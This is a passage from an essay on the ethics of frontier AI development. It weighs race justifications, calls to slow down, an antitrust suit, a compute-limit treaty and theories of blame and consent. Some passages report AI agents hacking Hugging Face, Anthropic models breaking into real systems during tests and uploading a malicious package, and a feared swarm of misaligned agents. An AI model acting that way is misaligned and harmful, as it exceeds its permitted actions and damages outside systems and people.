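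Many people would forgive George for accepting the job, but the main reason for him to accept is that he would work more slowly than the other man. A company that takes a reckless rival's place and then develops AI just as quickly cannot use George's case to justify itself.

If a careful company's entry into the race really does reduce everyone's chance of being killed, the company has quite a good justification. An *ex ante* contractualist, who looks at each person's prospects beforehand, would find nobody with a strong complaint. The taxi driver who jumps the lifting bridge has no such defence, because if he brakes, his passengers are safe whatever other drivers do. With AI, everyone on Earth is in effect a passenger in every taxi, so if one driver brakes, the others still endanger everyone.

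The claim holds only if a rival is close behind and is either less careful or more likely to misuse a working AI. Joining the race must also not make that rival hurry. People have often been wrong about their rivals. Physicists who had fled Hitler urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared a German one, but in late 1944 Allied investigators learned that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. In 1960 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, but satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was ahead.

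Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than missiles or planes, so two countries can easily disagree about who is winning. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that an American sprint could provoke it to start. A race would have three dangers: the other side might win, the fear of falling behind might lead to war, or people might lose control of AI. Chinese developers are close enough behind to make the worry about them reasonable. But a government that cites China as its reason to hurry needs evidence both that Chinese developers are close and that they are ready to take the same risks.

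The claim also cannot be true of everyone who makes it. If five companies each justify their work by pointing to a less careful competitor among the five, the least careful one must be wrong.

### "From the front, I can make others safer"

Anthropic justifies competing partly by its influence on other companies, as well as by the claim that someone else would build the technology anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses competition to spread them. When new employees chose Anthropic because of some good practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

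Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field by leading. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to run two races, one to better practices and one to superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, so he thinks the gain in practices does not justify the race to superintelligence. He also notes that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees but thinks the effect is weaker.

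The benefit of competing depends heavily on how Anthropic influences its rivals. Suppose that without Anthropic, rivals would launch an AI with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that Anthropic's own AI would have a 5% risk. By competing, Anthropic gets a 30% chance of launching first. If competition makes its rivals hurry and raises their risk to 12%, the overall risk is 9.9%, barely lower than if Anthropic had stayed out. If its example instead lowers their risk to 8%, the overall risk is 7.1%. These numbers are invented, but any honest defence of the strategy has to estimate both how much competition hurries rivals and how much Anthropic's example makes them safer.

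There is some evidence that one developer's safety measures can lead another to adopt more. When Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would too. In the two-team race model, if one team raises its safety from 0.5 to 0.6, the other's best reply is to raise its own to about 0.56, even if the first team is not ahead.

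Evidence that Anthropic sped up AI development is harder to collect, since nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without the company. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, adding a team to the race, and in most versions of the model an extra team increases the danger. To show that its benefits outweigh that danger, Anthropic would have to point to safety measures that its rivals would not have adopted without it, or would have adopted only much later. It also matters how much those measures reduce the risk. It is easier to get competitors to copy a hiring pitch or a published test than to delay a product.

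### From "untenable" to a call to slow down

In January 2026 Anthropic published the constitution it uses to train its AI model, Claude. The company wrote that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It described its own work as a bet that taking part is better than abstaining, and accepted full responsibility for its actions despite the conditions it works in. A company that thinks a sensible world would go more slowly cannot defend the present pace on its merits, and has to justify it by what its rivals would do.

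A few days later Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay. Kahn (2026) recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple enough for many groups to discover. He also argued that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on, because nobody could enforce an agreement with them. But he allowed that stronger evidence of danger might eventually justify much more significant action.

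The enforcement argument is a serious objection to a permanent worldwide halt, but a much weaker one to a short delay by companies that are ahead, since they can give up part of their lead without losing all of it. Amodei later moved towards this view. According to Mowshowitz, he wrote in November that the United States was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

Opinion in the industry shifted over the summer. Axios reports that in June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. In July OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. A week later, on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure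 not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a deliberate pace.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many of them wanted only the option of a pause. Signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and by one count about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, thought the statement was far too mild. He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and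 nobody would begin by praising the commutes it might make possible.

On 12 September, days after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, Amodei called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that building AI "too fast is reckless". He argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside every company, common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic promised to take only the first step by itself. Amodei also wrote that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn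 much about controlling dangerous ones.

Musk and Altman backed Amodei within hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of making a case to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a more careful version of the charge. He believes Amodei is sincere. But he observes that Anthropic was winning the race, that all the proposals would benefit it, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay its stock market launch. Karpf also doubts the comparison with supervisors inside banks, who are there because the government requires it. He thinks evaluators with no legal power, surrounded by much better-paid colleagues, would end up more like the accountants who approved Enron's books.

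A leader has more to gain than its rivals from a slowdown that preserves everyone's position. The support of Altman and Musk is only weak evidence against the idea that Anthropic alone would benefit, because Musk's company sells Anthropic data centre capacity and all the large companies might like rules that make it harder for newcomers to compete. Still, a self-interested person can give good advice. If Amodei is right about the danger, his motives don't justify rejecting a slowdown, though they are a reason to let someone else set the pace.

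### The antitrust suit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026), they claim that the companies' leaders had in effect publicly agreed to slow down, and that customers would get less for their money. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less or to improve their products more slowly, because such agreements deprive customers of the benefits of competition.

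Huamani (2026) writes in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* that the plaintiffs had no objection to a company that slows down on its own. They objected to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lawyer said that AI could kill everyone if self-serving private agreements controlled its safety. If the plaintiffs are right, the companies may legally slow down only if each decides to on its own, which each says would put it at too great a disadvantage.

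Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow exemption covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose another way to organise safety talks until political leaders take charge.

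The danger described in the suit is real, since companies that can agree to slow down can also use that agreement to protect their profits. But a catastrophe could also kill people who have never used a chatbot, and a slower, safer product may be good for them even if it is worse value for subscribers. A government can weigh the interests of both groups, which is a strong reason for it to set the pace, and legislation would also avoid much of the antitrust difficulty. In the meantime, antitrust law is no excuse for a company's failure to take more care on its own.

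### Is it enough to promise to slow down if others do?

A developer in a race might promise to slow down if its rivals do the same. Anthropic has moved towards promises of this kind. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier safety policy committed it to pausing development if its protections fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

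Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to following the industry recommendations only when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too. The company adds that the situation it fears had not yet arisen.

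Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, replies that the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar commitments, but concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was binding. One critic who responded to the post said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. If so, the provision for revision is a poor defence, because people may have joined the company, or refrained from criticising it, on the basis of what its staff told them. The change may also have weakened Anthropic's good influence on its rivals, who can now ask why they should make a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

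A company's promise to slow down if its competitors do is better than no promise, because it can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a problem that trust can solve. But if two companies each promise to slow down once the other has, both can keep their promises without ever slowing down. One of them has to go first, or they have to agree on a date. Each also has to be able to check that the other has slowed down, and a company that prefers to continue can always say it is not yet confident enough of that.

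A conditional promise therefore fulfills only part of a developer's duty. The developer also has to help bring about the condition, for example by funding research on verification, opening itself to inspection and supporting laws that would bind it. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, said that it would be "negligent" not to have a plan for slowing down. Signing such a statement has some value, but a chief executive gives up very little by doing so.

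A company has some duties whatever its rivals do, such as reporting incidents honestly and admitting evaluators. Anthropic made its promise about evaluators unconditional. Companies can also often survive some delay. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its training and stayed in business. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. These examples suggest that companies can slow down somewhat on their own, so a company that says it cannot should explain how much delay it could survive. If a developer believed that its own AI was more likely to cause a catastrophe than its rivals' AI, competition would give it no reason to continue. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI could not be built safely.

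### A treaty and the problem of checking it

A binding international agreement would remove the need for any company to go first. Soares's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted one in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI. The two governments would first form a two-member council, then bring in as many other countries as possible and pressure holdouts with export controls and sanctions. If those failed, the coalition would disrupt dangerous projects.

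The main limits are on the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train a model.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10^22 | No restriction |

The upper limit is strict. The drafters estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that many operations to train its R1 model, released in January 2025.

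Each side would suspect the other of cheating, so verification is central to the draft. It focuses on chips because developers need thousands of expensive, specialised ones to train the most advanced models, and only a few companies can make them. Governments would locate existing chips by tracing sales, monitoring electricity use, interviewing whistleblowers and carrying out inspections, and would track new chips from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

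By rough arithmetic, 16 such chips would take about two years to reach the prohibited number of operations, so a small secret cluster would make little progress with today's methods. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If methods became ten times as efficient, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about ten weeks. The drafters would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier. That ban would be much harder to check, because a researcher can work on a better algorithm with a notebook, and inspectors would have to depend largely on interviews and whistleblowers. It would also restrict what scientists may study, including some harmless uses of the same ideas.

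The treaty's drafters accept other drawbacks. People would lose some of the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and new surveillance powers could help authoritarian governments. The drafters also say the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, but they think waiting makes the problem harder because chips are spreading and the methods are improving.

Inspections could also increase the danger if the treaty were weak. In the race model, teams often take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are. An inspector who visits a data centre to check that a company has stopped training may learn how close it was to finishing. The draft proposes tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips, which would allow finer control with fewer inspections. Engineers would still have to develop these, so at first inspectors would need continuous physical access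 to the chips.

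## Who is to blame: knowledge, shared work and luck

Competition may excuse some people who act hastily even if it does not justify their haste. A justified act is not wrong, whereas an excused act is wrong but the person who did it deserves little or no blame. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle has an excuse. So even if it is wrong to hurry to build a dangerous technology, a particular engineer or executive who does so may not deserve blame. That depends on what they knew and what part they played, and perhaps on how things turned out.

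### Awareness and blame

The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan argue in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that all culpability is a form of recklessness. On their theory, people deserve blame when they show too little concern for others by choosing to impose a risk without good enough reason. How much blame they deserve depends on how much danger they believe they are creating and why they go ahead. A murderer is an extreme case, since he is sure he will cause harm and has a terrible reason for doing so. Someone who never notices a danger deserves no blame for it, because she has not chosen to expose anyone to it.

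Alexander and Ferzan also drop the requirement that the risk be substantial. A motorist who takes a tiny chance of hitting a cyclist just to frighten him is culpable, but one who takes a larger chance to get a dying child to hospital may not be.

On this theory, blame depends on how dangerous a person believes an action is, not on how dangerous it actually is. If a physicist wrongly believes that an experiment has a 10% chance of destroying a city, and runs it out of curiosity, she is as culpable as if she were right. Experts can therefore disagree about how dangerous AI is and still agree that a developer who believes it is very dangerous is very blameworthy for building it.

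On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed at the company, replied that Coxon was right. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said that it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees tended to worry more.

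In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport treats these replies as something like a confession. He accuses the companies of disregarding public safety while building what their own staff describe as a weapon of mass destruction. Newport doubts that AI agents based on language models can become superintelligent, and Alexander and Ferzan's theory shows why this is consistent with his accusation. People who think they are endangering billions of lives, and carry on without a good enough reason, are culpable even if they are wrong about the danger.

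Newport traces the danger to one kind of agent, which runs for days without supervision, has hacking tools and lacks the usual safeguards. He believes the companies could abandon such agents with almost no effect on their revenue. If he is right, commercial pressure is a poor excuse for building them. But developers also remove safeguards during tests to find out what a model could do at its worst, and without those tests they would know less about the danger. Newport goes too far when he says the researchers declared no interest in stopping. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, which may be a bad excuse but does not amount to indifference.

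Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person disregards a risk by going ahead despite it, even with great regret. Hubinger's statement is very good evidence that he is aware of a danger. The Next Web cautions that his figure is a personal estimate, not a measurement. This weakens it as evidence that AI is dangerous, but not as evidence of what he believes.

Hubinger's statement is much weaker evidence that he is making the danger worse. His figure covers everything any developer might do in the next ten years. If he thinks the risk of extinction is 10% with Anthropic in the race but would be 12% without it, he has no more reason to feel guilty than a firefighter who says the house will probably burn down. If he thinks the risk would be 8% without Anthropic, he believes his employer adds two percentage points, and his position is very hard to defend. His post does not make clear which he believes.

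The Next Web interprets the exchange more charitably, as evidence that the researchers are trapped rather than hypocritical, and are trying to reduce a risk they did not create. That description fits Hubinger, who works on alignment, better than Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the stage of training that gives a model most of its knowledge and general ability. It also fits Anthropic less well. Coxon later said that the company had largely started the latest race towards AI that improves itself, because its leaders thought the race was inevitable, and that OpenAI had to drop projects such as its video generator Sora in response. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed these remarks in *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026). Coxon is only one witness, but he had worked at both companies.

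Even so, Coxon called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" of the two in an interview cited by Gonzales (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He said he did not believe it was cutting corners, but he feared it would start to under pressure. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the compatible point in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough.

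Coxon said that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized" what was at stake, whereas Anthropic's staff understood it well. If awareness aggravates blame, this seems to imply, oddly, that Anthropic's staff are more culpable because they have thought harder about the danger. But people who understand a danger can take precautions, which reduce the risk they knowingly impose. The comparison also depends on why the others don't understand the danger.

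### Culpable ignorance

The philosopher Holly Smith examined this problem in a 1983 article, "Culpable Ignorance". In her main example, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He is trying to help and does not know that so much oxygen is dangerous, but he would have known if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal, as he should have. Smith calls his failure to read it a "benighting act" because it left him unaware of the danger when he treated the baby.

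It is hard to say what this doctor is to blame for. He meant well when he turned up the oxygen, so his fault seems to lie entirely in having left the journal unread. If so, he is no more culpable than a colleague who also ignored the journal but never had a premature baby to treat, which many people find hard to accept.

Another philosopher, Gideon Rosen, points out that the doctor may not have realised he ought to read the journal that week. If so, he is to blame for not reading it only if he is also to blame for that ignorance, and the search moves back to an earlier failure. Rosen thinks the search can end only at a moment when the person knew better and did the wrong thing anyway. Such moments are hard to identify from outside, so he concludes that people can rarely be confident in blaming anyone.

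An engineer at a frontier developer would struggle to claim innocent ignorance of the danger today, because somebody who works in the field and has never heard of it has probably avoided hearing about it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that people more senior than Coxon had issued much the same warning at least four times since 2023. Nolan mentions a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%.

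People can also hear a warning and explain it away. Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped make modern AI possible, admits in an open letter to AI researchers that he did this for years (Bengio, 2026). He played down colleagues' arguments and told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a solution in time. He calls this motivated reasoning, because he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. The release of ChatGPT made it impossible to keep explaining the warnings away.

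Bengio's account is harder to classify than Smith's example of the unread journal, because the arguments had reached him and he may never have consciously decided to ignore them. Ferzan calls a related state of mind "opaque recklessness", in which a person senses that what she is doing is dangerous but never spells out how. That seems to describe many people who work on powerful technologies. It makes them less culpable than someone who has calculated the odds and gone ahead, but more culpable than someone who had no inkling of the danger.

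Blame depends on what people believe or should have found out, and admitting a belief does not add to it. Companies would therefore not escape blame by discouraging their staff from estimating the danger or writing the estimates down. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible phrases for the press but express fear in private. If so, they are at least as aware of the danger as Hubinger, and partly responsible for the ignorance of investors and officials who relied on their public statements. Candour about the danger is one of the better things about the companies' conduct, although Newport complains that they are now "bragging" about it.

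Some developers may know all the facts and be mistaken about ethics. Coxon thinks that Anthropic's leaders are wrong to rely on consequentialist arguments for taking part in the race, and that people should stay out of such a race even if it is inevitable. Suppose he is right and they sincerely disagree. Rosen holds that moral ignorance can excuse people as ordinary ignorance can, and gives the example of an ancient slaveholder whose society gave him no reason to doubt slavery. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman replies that someone who does terrible things because of false moral views still cares too little about what matters. Her reply is harsh on the slaveholder, but even if Rosen is right, AI executives have a weaker excuse than the slaveholder because critics have been giving them the opposing arguments for years.

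### Staying or leaving

On 8 October Bengio called on researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He accepts that they have real reasons to stay, since insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks their safety work is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the company's main aim of making the next model easier to release. He also rejects the argument that each company has to win because only it can be trusted. He is open about his own interest in the matter. He runs LawZero, a nonprofit developer of safer AI, and says it needs people like his readers.

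Coxon's advice is easiest to defend for people in his old position. A researcher who makes models more capable contributes directly to the danger, and the likelihood that somebody else will take the job is a weak excuse. According to Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. This suggests he meant what he said, although he still owns shares in OpenAI.

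The case for leaving is less clear for alignment researchers. If they all left, the companies would probably keep building models, and those models would be less safe. But a company may respond to a safety discovery by launching earlier, and the public may then gain nothing from it. A researcher who stays should therefore ask whether the company would delay a model because of what she found. If it would, her work can justify staying. If she expects her findings only to speed up the next release, Bengio's argument applies to her too.

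Some of the effect of Coxon's resignation also depended on people who stayed. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The blogger paddo (2026) argues in *I Agree With Jacob* that they spread so far because current employees confirmed them. Researchers had been resigning with similar warnings for two years, and their companies had mostly kept quiet. An insider who publicly contradicts the company may do more good than one who leaves silently.

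The hardest attitude to excuse is the one Coxon described to *Time* magazine, in a passage that Bengio quotes. He said that many colleagues had resigned themselves to the race and concluded that the best they could do was keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible. Some thought there was a decent chance that the whole thing would spiral out of control. Those people know about the danger and have stopped asking whether they could do anything about it.

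### The problem of many hands

Thousands of people contribute to a powerful AI model, so even if the result is disastrous, it may be hard to find anyone who deserves much of the blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. He preferred to judge each official by what they contributed and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected blaming the person at the top, who may have known little, and blaming everybody equally, which would hold a typist as responsible as a minister.

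Ibo van de Poel and his colleagues later defined the problem more exactly as one where a group is responsible for something but none of its members is. In their account, a person is to blame only if he was a capable moral agent, helped to cause the outcome, could have known about it, was free to act otherwise and did something wrong. Every member can escape blame by failing to meet a different condition. For example, one did not know, another had no choice, and a third knew and could have acted but had no duty to.

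The sinking of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* comes close to such a case. In March 1987 the ferry left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The crewman responsible for closing the doors was asleep. The officer who should have checked them had gone to his post on the bridge, and the captain could not see the doors. Captains had asked the company for a light to show whether the doors were shut, but managers had refused. In 1990 a judge stopped the company's manslaughter trial because English law then required the prosecution to prove that at least one very senior person was guilty, and it could not. Parliament changed the law in 2007, so a court can now convict a company for the way its senior managers organised its work.

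AI developers divide work in a similar way, and each group can offer a partial excuse. An engineer may understand one component well but have no say over when the company releases the model. Executives have more control and more information, so their excuse is the pressure they are under. Karpf describes a few companies racing for customers and investors' money with little regulation to restrain them, and Bengio agrees that shareholders and profit constrain chief executives. That excuse has limits. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors are legally required to balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose and cannot say that the law obliges them to put profit first.

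Investors supply the money but rarely take part in technical decisions, and many own only a few shares through a pension fund. They can still learn a good deal about the risks. American companies have to disclose serious risks before they sell shares to the public, and Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* reports that Anthropic's prospectus acknowledges existential ones. A small shareholder who reads this and buys anyway has almost no effect on what the company does. A large fund is more to blame if it could press the directors to slow down but presses them to grow faster instead.

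Governments build few of the models, but they can restrain every competitor in a country at once, which companies say they cannot do themselves. In September, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* told member states that the companies admit their products could be catastrophic, offer no convincing technical solution and say they are locked in a race. Those governments can hardly claim that nobody warned them. Some share in the fault more actively. Huamani notes, for example, that the Trump administration has been keen to win the race against China. A government can fairly say that it cannot control foreign developers, but this does not explain a failure to regulate its own.

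An AI agent can widen the gap further by doing something nobody asked for. Gonzales describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises, because staff had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Nobody at Anthropic intended this. The staff's mistake looks like negligence if they believed the test was sealed off, but it would be reckless if they knew that nobody had checked. One incident took place in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Now that the company knows what happened, it could not call another such accident a mere oversight.

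In its analysis, Anthropic attributed some of the behaviour to "recklessness" in the models, which had continued with their tasks despite the possibility of harm. Even if software can be reckless, people deserve no less blame for what it does, just as owners are still to blame for what their dangerous dogs do.

Dividing the work does not have to divide the blame, although Glover divided the harm equally among his bandits. If two people jointly pay a killer, each is fully to blame for the murder. Blame depends on what each person chose to take part in, so the shares can add up to much more than 100%. An engineer who knowingly helps to build something that may kill everyone cannot excuse himself by pointing to a thousand colleagues who did the same.

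The problem of many hands still arises for people who had little knowledge or control. To address it, Van de Poel recommends making particular people responsible in advance for preventing particular harms. A company could require a named executive to approve each release in writing and state how large a risk she believes it carries. If something then went wrong, she could not claim that the decision was someone else's.

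### Gambles that succeed

Suppose a company takes a 10% risk of extinction to build a superintelligence in 2030. The AI kills nobody, and the company uses it to cure most diseases. This outcome cannot change whether the company's leaders were reckless when they took the risk. But most people would treat the leaders as heroes, and would have condemned them if the AI had started killing people.

Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams named this problem *moral luck* in a pair of papers from 1976. Nagel imagines two equally drunk drivers who swerve onto the pavement. One hits a pedestrian, and the other finds the pavement empty. People blame the first driver far more, although the only difference between the two is something neither controlled, and most people also believe that nobody deserves blame for what they cannot control. The law also punishes the driver who causes harm more severely. Under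 the *Model Penal Code*, recklessly killing someone can ordinarily bring up to ten years in prison, while recklessly endangering them brings at most one.

Alexander and Ferzan follow the second. They hold that a person's culpability is complete once she has released a risk she can no longer control, and that what happens next adds nothing. As a compromise, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman argues that the unlucky driver is to blame for *more things*, because he must answer for a death, but is not *more to blame*. This accounts for most of what people want to say about the two drivers. The unlucky driver owes the dead pedestrian's family something that the lucky driver does not owe to anyone, even though the two behaved equally badly.

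Results also matter because they are evidence of how careful a developer was. Suppose half of all developers are careful and run a 1% risk of disaster, and the other half are careless and run a 20% risk. A disaster raises the chance that the developer was careless from 50% to about 95%, which is a good reason to suspect recklessness. A success lowers that chance only to about 45%, so it does little to rule recklessness out.

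Williams was more willing to let success justify a gamble. He imagines a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Tahiti. Nobody can tell beforehand whether he will become a great artist, and Williams thinks that only success could justify his choice. If he arrived and painted badly, he would have been wrong about himself, but if an injury on the way ended his career, he would never find out whether he had been right. Similarly, a company that claims it can control a superintelligence would be proved wrong if it lost control of one, but not if a war interrupted its work.

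Yet Williams thought that success might let the painter justify himself to himself, while his wife and children would still have every right to reproach him. This limit is serious when a company has gambled with eight billion lives, because people may be delighted with the cures and still resent the risk. The taxi driver's passengers might feel the same way if his jump got them home in time for a birth.

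Amodei writes in his November essay that building AI is not like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build it. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts that careful work will be enough without arguing for it. Careful builders can improve the odds, but the outcome may still depend partly on luck. Amodei's view also implies more responsibility for builders who hold it, because the more the result depends on their choices, the less they could blame bad luck if it went wrong.

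Nagel noticed that luck also affects which moral tests people face. A man who emigrated from Germany to Argentina before the war and lived a harmless life might have become an officer in a Nazi camp if he had stayed. Many programmers who condemn the frontier developers would probably have accepted a job from one. This does not excuse the people who did accept, but it is a reason for their critics to be modest.

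Judging developers by results is misleading in another way when the risk is existential, because nobody would be left to condemn a gamble that ended in extinction. If humanity took ten independent gambles, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone, it would have about a 35% chance of surviving them all. But any survivors would see ten successes out of ten, and might conclude that the developers had known what they were doing, as people are tempted to conclude about Trinity.

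## Who bears the risk, who gains and who has agreed

A gamble that succeeds may still have been unfair to the people it endangered. In February 1946 the American military governor of the Marshall Islands asked the 167 inhabitants of Bikini Atoll to leave so that the United States could test atomic bombs there, telling them it was for the good of mankind. They agreed, expecting to return soon. The United States exploded 23 nuclear devices at Bikini over the next twelve years, and the islanders' descendants still cannot safely live there.

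The tests were unfair to the islanders, even if they helped to prevent a third world war and so saved far more people than they harmed. Officials in Washington made the decision, people all over the world would have benefited, and one small community lost its home. Anyone who looked only at totals would have to approve of the tests, because totals leave out who was harmed and who benefited. The islanders' agreement does not remove the unfairness, since they lived under military rule and nobody told them they might never go back.

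### Sharing a danger on unequal terms

When the same people choose a risk, gain from it and face it, as mountaineers do, outsiders have little reason to object. Hansson's questions about who does each of these things matter when the answers differ. With advanced AI, executives and investors make most of the decisions and share the gains with their customers, while a catastrophe would harm everyone on Earth. The executives would die in it too, but unlike a farmer in Malawi, they chose the risk and will become very rich if all goes well.

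Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds, and showed them one another's reasons between rounds. The experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, but thought governing bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI were the most responsible for dealing with the risks. Saeri and colleagues call this mismatch a form of moral hazard, in which people can take risks whose harms fall on others. The mismatch becomes unjust when the responsible party keeps the profits from a risk and leaves other people with the losses. It is not unjust in itself, since engineers are rightly more responsible than drivers for whether a bridge stands up.

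People in poorer countries have had especially little say. Jecker and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 84 sets of guidelines on AI ethics, more than a third of them from the United States and Britain and none from Africa or South America. They also mention Mozambique, where about 90% of people had no internet access and the average household therefore produced no digital data. AI systems trained on other people's data may serve such a household badly, so it could gain less from AI than a household in California while running the same risk of extinction. But a village without a doctor might gain more than California from cheap medical advice, and would lose more if the advice came late. The uneven distribution is a reason to give poorer countries a say and a share of the benefits, but not necessarily to go slower.

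Developers cannot get permission from people who are not yet born. Some bioethicists have argued about whether future generations would consent to genetic changes that they will inherit, but Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, thinks the whole debate rests on confusion. Developers can still harm or protect future people's interests, which the timing models weigh very differently, so present people's duties to them must rest on something other than consent.

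### Informed consent and the veto

Surgeons explain an operation and let the patient refuse it, which is a well-tried way of making a risk fair to the person who faces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that this right to refuse gives a single non-expert a veto, even against the will of many others. Häggström finds it plausible at first glance that Sam Altman would likewise act immorally if he risked other people's lives without their informed consent.

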